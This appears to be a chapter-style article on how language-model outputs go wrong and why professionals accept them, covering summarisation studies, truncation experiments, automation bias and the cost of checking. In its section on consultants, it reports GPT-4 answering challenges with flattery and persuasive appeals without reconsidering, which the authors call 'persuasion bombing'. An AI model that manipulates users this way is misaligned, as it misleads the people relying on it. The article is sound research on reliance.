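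Any summary leaves something out, and qualifications are easy to lose because the sentence still reads well without them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and looked for conclusions broader than those in the originals. They counted a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", put a result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One of the originals concluded that weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, omitting the dose and duration and adding the claim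 of safety.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of their summaries, contain at least one broad conclusion. In the right-hand column, the prompt also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
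| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The warning roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion across the models, with Claude as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation. They also suspect that human raters in post-training favour confident, widely applicable answers over hedged ones.

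People overgeneralise as well, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with the experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. These experts set a demanding standard, and press officers might have done worse. Some of the changes are slight. The researchers counted a summary as broader if it reported that coffee "does not" increase a type of irregular heartbeat where the abstract had "did not", and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the wider claim. The dulaglutide summary is more serious because a doctor could prescribe the drug based on it.

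Later tests found that newer models can also change how certain a claim sounds when they rewrite it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then measured whether the degree of certainty changed. They used GPT-5.4-mini to make the comparisons. Its judgments matched the consensus of human annotators better than the average annotator's did, although the annotators often disagreed with one another. When rewriting scientific findings as news, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of its versions, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. Certainty changed in 24% of news stories that people had written about the same findings, though those writers had worked under different conditions.

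Most of the models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, but about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's changes made the finding sound less certain. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in the radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An incident report can easily go through several rewrites between the analyst and the board, and any of them could change "the attacker may have used a stolen password" to "the attacker used a stolen password."

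The two studies' findings on remedies conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of 0, the least random setting, cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that the same setting increased distortion in every model. Their instructions to preserve meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the original certainty lowered the average rate of distortion in news rewriting from 64% to 42%, whereas the earlier warning against inaccuracies had backfired. The studies used different models, and one measured the scope of claims while the other measured their certainty, so both may be right. But an operator can't rely on either the setting or the prompt as a general fix.

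Singha Roy and colleagues examined whole reports, for which a model has to weigh many documents that may conflict. They use the term "smoothing" for a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than the documents as a whole justify. For each main conclusion, one agent searched the cited documents for support and another searched for anything that limited or contradicted it. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more meant it was materially misleading. On one set of research questions, 27% of conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3 or more, as did 52% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Peters and Chin-Yee had recommended Claude for summarising science, but these results suggest that such advice may not apply to new tasks or newer models.

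Checking a citation often fails to expose smoothing because the cited page does support the claim. One report concluded that a newer way of generating images looked more promising than the approach behind the Stable Diffusion models. A paper it cited describes a model of the newer kind that beat SDXL, a Stable Diffusion model, in human ratings, but a table in the same paper shows it losing to SDXL on another test. A reader who checks the citation and stops at the human ratings will miss the conflicting result.

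*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* provides some evidence on the other side. It compared summaries of a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with experts' summaries, and found no significant differences. However, a consensus statement is a favourable case, because its writers have already settled most of the conflicts that a model might otherwise smooth over.

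Models also omit important information in tasks other than summarising. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (Ni, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Llama 3.3 70B on 2,075 mental-health queries, which GPT-4o wrote partly from situations that people described in online support forums. Three annotators marked each response for hallucination, meaning incorrect or invented clinical content, and for omission, meaning that it lacked important guidance one would reasonably expect, even if the user had not asked for it. They found hallucinations in 6.5% of responses and omissions in 13.2%.

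For queries about crisis and suicide, the hallucination rate was only 4.3%, but 36.2% of the responses omitted something important. By hallucination rate alone, this would have ranked among the model's safer topics. The annotators could spot the omissions because they knew what a response should include, such as advice on where to get urgent help.

Ni and colleagues also matched failed responses with similar queries that the model had handled properly, and found that omissions tended to follow longer and more complicated descriptions. Llama 3.3 is now an old model and was the worst in the table above, so current models may well omit less.

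### Truncation and lost structure

A model ends an answer by generating a special end token, which, like any other token, can come at the wrong point. Software also sets a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it stops there, even mid-sentence. In long outputs, a model can lose its place in the material it is working through and skip part of it, which can be even harder to notice than a list that ends early.

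In an October 2026 experiment, Kutomanov measured such failures using a task with exactly one right answer. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, received a meaningless text of common nouns, ten to a line, and a list of rules such as "replace *lake* with *stone*". It had to copy out the text, apply every rule and change nothing else. The texts ran from 20 to 10,240 words and the lists from 1 to 256 rules, and every correct answer fitted within the model's output limit. A program worked out the correct text and compared it with the model's output line by line. Office work includes similar tasks, such as replacing the usernames in a log with codes before sending it to a contractor.

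Kutomanov counted an answer as collapsed if the model stopped before the end of the text, or if it skipped, merged or added lines so that later lines were in the wrong places. A wrong word did not count, and neither did a missing word if the next line was in the right place. Of the 2,958 answers, 995 (33.6%) collapsed. This is not a rate for everyday use, because the tasks ranged from trivial to overwhelming.

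Kutomanov also fitted a formula for the probability of collapse, ψ, in a text of v words where a share p of the words need replacing:

ln(ψ/(1 − ψ)) = −20.0 + 2.40 × log₂(v/20) + 12.25 × p^0.71

When a quarter of a text's words need replacing, the formula gives a probability of about 13% at 1,000 words and about 63% at 2,000 words. Each doubling of the length multiplies the odds by about 11. If every line carried the same small risk, doubling the length would only roughly double the odds, so the risk per line must grow as the answer gets longer.

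At a given length and density, the number of rules did not affect the collapse rate, but it did affect individual replacements. Under the easiest conditions, GPT-4o mini could apply about 37 rules and still get 95% of replacements right. Kutomanov tentatively suggests that a model keeps its place in a text by matching the last few words it has produced with the same words in the input. A replacement word appears nowhere in the input, so each one breaks the match. If this is correct, a long log with many names to replace is close to the worst case.

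The experiment did not include newer models, and Kutomanov sees no reason to assume they would follow the same pattern. Older research has found similar failures in ordinary prose. In one test Kutomanov reviews, models had to write long documents with many parts, such as a diary with an entry for every week or day of a year. Qwen2-72B, a 2024 model, completed 94.3% of the parts in the 16,000-token version and 66.2% in the 32,000-token version.

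In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generated artificial prompts and repeatedly narrowed the search to those that produced the most extreme responses. They found excessively long answers in all twelve models they tested, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also tested ten of the models, all with openly available weights, for answers that loop through the same phrases, and found such answers. The prompts were unlike normal requests, so the results show that these failures are possible in current models but not how often an operator would meet them. An answer that continues until it reaches the maximum length is cut off before its end, where a report often gives its recommendation.

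### Contradiction

An answer can contradict itself because its sources disagree. The Norvane assessment may have said data was in both Ireland and Singapore because the model drew on a different document for each paragraph. A version that mentioned only Ireland would read better but be more dangerous, because the analyst would see no reason to check it.

Sometimes an answer's reasoning does not support its verdict. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* describes a case in which GPT-5 was asked whether surgically fixing the shoulder blade improves arm function in people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 wrote that there were no randomised trials and that all the data were observational, but it still gave the verdict "yes". The correct label was "no evidence". A careful reader could catch the mismatch, but a program that stored only the verdict would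 record an unqualified "yes".

Other contradictions appear only when someone compares two answers, because a fact can be present in one run and absent from the next. Suppose a model includes the new administrator account in 80% of its summaries of the incident. If two managers each request a summary, there is a 32% chance that only one of them learns about the account, and a 4% chance that neither does. Disagreement between runs can be a warning sign, but in the 4% of cases where both summaries omit the account, they agree and are both incomplete.

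Averages can hide this kind of variation. When Peters and Chin-Yee gave several models the same texts again, the overall frequency of broad conclusions did not change significantly. But they measured the type of wording, and a model can overgeneralise at a steady rate while dropping a different qualification each time.

Small changes to a request can also change the result. Kutomanov describes a study by Dong and colleagues in which a model received credit for a task only if it succeeded on several close variants, including paraphrases and versions with a distracting addition. Results fell by as much as 61.8% compared with ordinary scoring. The score of GPT-5, the most robust model, fell by 18.3%, equivalent to a drop from 90 successes in 100 to about 74. Those tasks tested whether models follow instructions about the form of an answer. The wording of a factual question can also change which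 information the model selects. "Is it safe to reconnect the server?" and "What could go wrong if we reconnect the server?" may produce two accurate answers that point to opposite decisions.

Long conversations are another source of inconsistency, because everything the model has already written becomes part of its input. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated conversations in which the user's request started out incomplete, with details emerging over several turns. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the models received full instructions for the same tasks at the start. The models' aptitude, roughly what they achieve when things go well, declined somewhat, while their reliability fell sharply. Once they went wrong, they generally did not recover.

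At the water company, an analyst might first ask whether a login from Portugal is suspicious when the engineer is on holiday there. The model answers that it looks like ordinary travel. Three turns later, the analyst pastes in the log with the 02:21 entry. The earlier reassurance is still in the input, so the model is more likely to give another reassuring answer than if the log had come first.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to a gap between what the user means and how the model interprets an incomplete request, rather than simply to unreliable models. They report that a method for closing this gap substantially reduces the loss. An older experiment in Kutomanov's review is consistent with the view that models can often do the task but lose track of what the user wants. In conversations of up to 20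 turns, repeating all the user's requirements at the end of the input raised the share that models met by 22.3 percentage points. An analyst who suspects that a conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one with the complete request and all the evidence than to keep correcting the old one.

SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov also describes, tests whether models keep to a user's instructions over 50 turns. Between the first turn and the last, accuracy fell by more than 11% with a single instruction and by more than 38% with several at once. The model that graded the answers rejected 11.5% of correct ones, which makes the smaller drop doubtful but is unlikely to explain the larger one. If the analyst asks at the start for a mark beside every claim without a supporting document, and the model stops adding the marks by the fortieth turn, the later answers will look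 better supported than the earlier ones.

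## Why professionals accept false answers

A false answer causes harm when somebody accepts it. The analyst at the water company has the Norvane Controls folder open beside the model's assessment and could ask Norvane for a copy of its certificate before approving anything. But people in that position often accept the machine's answer without looking further. Psychologists studied this habit in flight simulators long before language models existed.

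### Automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a Georgetown University security-policy brief, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that this habit can erode people's ability to control the AI systems they use.

The idea comes from aviation research. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the people without it did better. Aviation Today (2000) reported that the volunteers were 80 students, half of whom had the aid, and that those with the aid had a far lower response rate than those with only the flight instruments.

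People using an aid of this kind can make two types of error. In an error of commission, the person follows bad advice. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Automation*, a report from the same research programme, compared identical events with and without the aid and concluded that the omission errors came from having the aid, not from general carelessness. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events it handled correctly.

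At the water company, approving Norvane because of the false certificate would be an error of commission. Reconnecting the remote-access server because the six-line summary did not mention the new administrator account would be an error of omission. Omission errors may be even harder to avoid with a language model than with a cockpit monitor. A monitor has a fixed list of faults to report, but nobody has specified everything a summary should contain.

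Later research extended the work to process control, in which an operator supervises a system such as a chemical plant through instruments and alarms. Researchers considered complacency, meaning too little checking of an automated system, as a possible cause of commission errors. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for the operator's attention. A duty manager might read the logs behind a summary when one incident is open, but probably won't when four are.

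*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, cites a study of software that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### The cost of checking

Accepting an answer without checking it is not always a mistake. Checks take time, and most answers may be right. If p is the chance that an answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer and C the cost of a check that always finds the error, then checking pays when

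p × L > C

Suppose that 2% of the model's supplier assessments contain a serious error, that acting on one costs the company $50,000, and that a check takes $200 of an analyst's time. The expected loss from an unchecked assessment is 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000, so each check saves $800 on average. An analyst who believes the error rate is 0.2% will calculate an expected loss of only $100 and skip the check. The analyst's reasoning is sound, but the estimated error rate is too low by a factor of ten. With these costs, checking saves money on average whenever the error rate is above $200/$50,000, or 0.4%.

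Over 100 assessments, skipping the checks saves $20,000 but loses an average of $100,000. The analyst may not notice for some time, because at a 2% error rate there is a 36% chance that 50 assessments in a row contain no serious error. An analyst who doesn't check also has few other ways to discover that the true rate is higher than 0.2%.

If the rate really is 0.2%, skipping the check is the better policy, even though the company will lose $50,000 about once in 500 assessments. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that most studies judge reliance by its outcome, so accepting a wrong answer always counts as overreliance. The alternative is to judge it by what the person could expect beforehand. The review quotes the example of someone who is right 60% of the time and has a system that is right 99.999% of the time.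 If that person is unsure and follows the system, the decision is reasonable even when the system turns out to be wrong.

The formula assumes that a check finds every error. Real checks miss some, so the expected saving should be multiplied by the share of errors the check finds. In the example above, a check that finds only 15% of serious errors saves $150 per assessment but costs $200. Checking each line of a summary against its source, as the colleague did with the server logs, doesn't find omissions.

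The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the analyst spends the two hours while the company or its customers bear most of the loss. If the analyst expects to suffer only a tenth of the harm, perhaps through a bad appraisal, the personal stake is $100 and the check no longer looks worthwhile. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a March 2026 paper on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

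Checking an AI answer costs more under time pressure. Two hours may be worth $200 on an ordinary day and far more on the afternoon before a deadline. Axios also points out that double-checking can use up the hours the AI tool saved. Checking costs even more when an employer has already counted on those hours and assigned other work to fill them.

People also seldom do the calculation. Passi and colleagues note that users often treat the fluency, length and speed of generated material as signs of accuracy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. This fits the formula if checking becomes harder and nothing else changes. But an answer that is hard to verify may also be more likely to be wrong, in which case people defer more when they most need to check.

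### When people say they check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their everyday use of ChatGPT. Of those who used such tools, 38% said they always verified the output, 51% selectively and 11% never. Those who checked selectively often decided by the stakes, verifying material for work or a university essay but not simple facts or answers to personal questions.

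One respondent described something close to the cost formula. They were more likely to verify an answer if a mistake would have a greater impact, if they knew too little to judge it, or if it seemed illogical. Others relied on a gut feeling that something was strange. Ryser and colleagues think intuition can be a useful quick filter but warn that it can produce unjustified confidence. Intuition would not have helped with Norvane, because there is nothing strange about an industrial equipment supplier holding a security certificate.

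The survey is better evidence of people's intentions than of their behaviour. Some respondents said both that they always verified the output and that they accepted its summaries uncritically. Two others lost trust during the survey when they saw an example of a hallucination, and one had already used ChatGPT to summarise many texts. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much.

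### The gap between models' confidence and users' confidence

Selective checking works well only if people can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 participants in the United States. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

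The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which participants never saw. For a multiple-choice question, this was the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer. For a short-answer question, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and took the probability it assigned to "true".

Steyvers and colleagues used a statistic called AUC to measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The confidence of participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, so an operator who checks the answers that feel doubtful will do only a little better than one who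 checks answers at random.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC, a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", a difference too small to matter. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

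Most participants knew little about the subjects. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time because the researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence. A specialist working on familiar material should do better than these participants. But many professionals use a model for questions outside their field, and a security analyst who asks about Irish data-protection law is in much the same position as the participants.

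Showing users the model's confidence would help only as far as that confidence is accurate. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested current commercial models on a range of tasks and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. Users would therefore have to discount a model's confidence most heavily on difficult questions, where a second opinion is most useful.

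### Physicians given wrong advice

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that human oversight of AI output depends on people reviewing it effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan tested this with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the trial.

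Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the model.

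Reviewers who did not know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Physicians with error-free advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. These averages cover all six cases, although only three had flawed advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the affected cases was about 28 points.

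The trial had no group without the model, so it cannot show whether these physicians would have done better on their own. It also did not include physicians without the training, who might have done worse. A model that is wrong in half of all cases is also unusual. Still, the physicians were free to disregard the advice and had other diagnostic resources, so the results are good evidence that a short course does not fully protect people against accepting false answers.

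*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial in which 72 physicians with AI training used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The researchers derived the scores and colours from the ratings of three other models. The physicians who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This fits the cost formula, since the information gave them a better estimate of p for each case. Because the same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the ratings, the trial cannot separate their effects.

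### A reliable assistant that begins to fail

Unlike the physicians, most operators see a model give many good answers before a bad one. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this sequence with 917 people in the United States and Britain. Participants answered three rounds of three questions about short news and history videos, on subjects such as the 2025 Louvre robbery. Some had only the videos, while others could also question an assistant, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, that could process the videos. For some of those with the assistant, the researchers instructed it to give plausible but false answers in the third round.

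When the assistant worked properly, it raised accuracy by 27 to 35 percentage points among participants who had not watched the part of the video that contained the answer. In the third round, participants who had skipped that part and had the deceptive assistant were right only about 20% of the time, roughly 30 points below those who had also skipped it but had no assistant. Among participants who had watched the relevant part, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by only 5 to 9 points.

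Participants' confidence in their answers stayed near 4.5 out of 5 whether the assistant was helpful, deceptive or absent. A few people became suspicious. When the assistant was deceptive, the share who asked it and then watched the relevant part of the video rose from 7.9% to 15.7% for short videos and from 9.9% to 13.8% for longer ones. Checking would have taken a few minutes at most, since every video was under four minutes long.

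These were paid online workers with little to lose from a wrong answer, so the cost formula would not predict much checking. The third round was also extreme, with more than 90% of the assistant's answers false. Møller and colleagues say the results reflect trust built in the earlier rounds, not how people would treat an assistant that was unreliable from the start. The experiment is therefore more relevant to an established office tool that fails after an update or that an attacker has tampered with.

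A better model may not reduce the number of errors that people accept, because its users may catch a smaller share of them. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and its users catch nine errors in ten, 1% of its answers are accepted errors. If a newer model is wrong only 2% of the time but its users, impressed by its record, catch only one error in five, the share rises to 1.6%.

### Consultants who challenged the model

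*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports a 2023 experiment with 758 employees of the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). On 18 tasks within GPT-4's abilities, consultants who used it finished 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. The researchers gave a different group a business problem chosen because it was beyond GPT-4. Senior BCG staff had designed the problem, which combined figures with interviews, to resemble the consultants' normal work.

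| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Average rating for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to write prompts | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The group with the most help was the fastest and wrote the most coherent answers, but it was also wrong most often. A manager who judged the work by how well it read would have preferred the less accurate groups.

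*How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Walsh, describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while deciding which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies. When a consultant first asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and detail to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same conclusion. After further challenges, they used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

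Stackpole (2026), in the *Harvard Business Review*, gives the sample as 244 consultants. This may be compatible with the figure of 72, because 244 consultants in the earlier experiment used GPT-4 on the harder problem, and the 72 may be those who tried to validate its answers. If so, fewer than a third of the group tried.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the study used a 2023 model and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor without being manipulative. The model's age limits what the study can show about current models. The second objection matters less for a consultant who wants to know whether the recommendation is sound, because the consultant can still mistake a persuasive defence of a debatable answer for evidence.

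Models can also give way when they are right. Passi and colleagues cite research in which models often apologised and changed correct answers after a user asked, "Are you sure?" Whether the model defends its answer or changes it, the reply comes from the same model that produced the first answer, so it is weak evidence of which answer is right. The BCG study recommends checking facts outside the chat, which for the analyst means asking to see Norvane's certificate.

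### Whether expertise protects

Knowing the subject should help professionals catch false answers, because it makes checking faster. A radiologist can compare a suggested reading with the scan in seconds, while a novice might need to ask a colleague. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product but the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

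| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread more than half of the scans. All three experience groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that measured only overall accuracy with a mostly reliable tool would see little difference between them.

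Other medical studies report similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with incorrect output. Less experienced doctors also have more to gain from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved their diagnoses of rare blood disorders but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

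Training in using AI did not reliably protect professionals from errors. The BCG consultants who received an overview of how to write prompts did worse on the hard problem than those who received only GPT-4, and the Pakistani physicians accepted errors despite 20 hours of training. Subject knowledge also has limits. An experienced engineer might notice an impossible pump pressure but would have to look up whether Norvane holds a certificate.

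Experts can also reject correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial with 50 US physicians, access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% with conventional resources alone. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians with access must have disregarded good suggestions or never obtained them, perhaps because their questions were less effective than the researchers'.

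Passi and colleagues call the rejection of correct output under-reliance, and attribute it to people overestimating themselves or underestimating the system. A bad experience could also cause it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 31% of respondents described a significant loss of trust because of hallucinations. If the analyst reacted that way to the false certificate, they might dismiss a later, correct warning that Norvane's devices install unsigned updates.

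## How readers respond to contradictions, sources and stated doubt

The analyst could have spotted one flaw in the assessment of Norvane Controls without consulting another source. It listed all customer data as stored in Ireland, then listed customers' support logs as stored in Singapore. Other features of an answer, such as a link to a source or the words "I'm not sure", might also prompt a reader to check it. Experiments have tested whether these features help people reject wrong answers or only make them more doubtful of answers in general.

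### Explanations, links and contradictions

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One participant had to decide whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The participant noticed the discrepancy, asked three more rounds of questions about the details and reached the right answer. Such persistence was unusual. In the first part of the sessions, ChatGPT's first reply was wrong 13 times, and in nine of those cases participants submitted the same wrong answer.

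The main experiment, in August 2024, had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictitious AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and made half of them wrong. Each response included an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and nobody told them how often Theta was right.

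The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Even without an explanation or links, they agreed with its wrong answers more often than its right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
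| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to follow Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.

When the model is usually right, people would do better with both links and explanations, even though these figures seem to favour links alone. If a model answers a share q of questions correctly, the figures imply that people who see only links will be right 73.4% × q + 31.8% × (1 − q) of the time. People who see both will be right 79.9% × q + 23.1% × (1 − q) of the time, which is higher when q is above about 57%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right on 69% of questions with links alone and 74% with both. People with links alone would still miss slightly fewer of the model's errors, 6.8 per hundred questions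 compared with 7.7. This assumes that people would treat a better model as they treated Theta.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers also contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but gave the country's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction, 83.3% of those whose explanations did not, and about 73% of those with no explanation. A contradiction therefore cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but participants still accepted most of the contradictory answers.

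These contradictions may not be typical. The researchers got the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They judged the results similar to ordinary replies, but a model may contradict itself more often when justifying an answer someone else chose than when making its own mistake. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment could not show whether contradictions also put people off right answers.

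### Contradictions in right answers

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) filled that gap with a later experiment, reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them*. In August 2025, they gave the same kind of task to 604 people, none of whom used language models more than about twice a week. This time they put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally often. For example, one response contained the correct statement that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, then a claim that the government had completely banned diving there, then a claim that licensed companies offered dives.

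Contradictions reduced agreement with the answers from 85% to 62%. Participants also spent about 77 seconds on a question instead of 57, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question rose from 22% to 43%. Yet participants were right 44.9% of the time with contradictory answers and 45.1% with consistent ones, because the contradictions led them to reject about one right answer for every wrong one.

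Participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines were warier of contradictory answers than the other participants, and agreed with 57% of them. But this extra wariness won't make anyone more accurate if contradictions are equally common in right and wrong answers.

The two experiments are compatible, because a contradiction is evidence of an error only if wrong answers contain contradictions more often than right ones do. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of questions and contradicts itself in 25% of its wrong answers. If it also contradicts itself in 2% of its right answers, then 43 of every 1,000 answers will contain a contradiction, and 25 of those 43 (58%) will be wrong. If it contradicts itself in 25% of its right answers too, only 10% of contradictory answers will be wrong, the same as for answers without a contradiction. Kim and colleagues found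 no contradictions in right answers, but a sample of twelve is too small to rule out a true rate of around 20%.

Participants also had only two answers to choose from, so rejecting one meant choosing the other. An analyst who notices the conflict between Ireland and Singapore can instead ask Norvane where it keeps the data. Contradictions are probably more useful at work than in these experiments, provided there is time to follow them up.

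### Links that few people open

In the Theta experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link. When Theta was wrong, even those who opened a link usually answered incorrectly. They were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for participants who had links but did not open them. Part of that gap may exist because more careful people open links.

Both the presence of links and their content affected people. In written comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers for lacking sources. Rejecting unsourced answers would not protect them from a false answer with irrelevant links. All the links in the experiment led to real, relevant pages, whereas the references in the HalluHard tests often did not support the claim.

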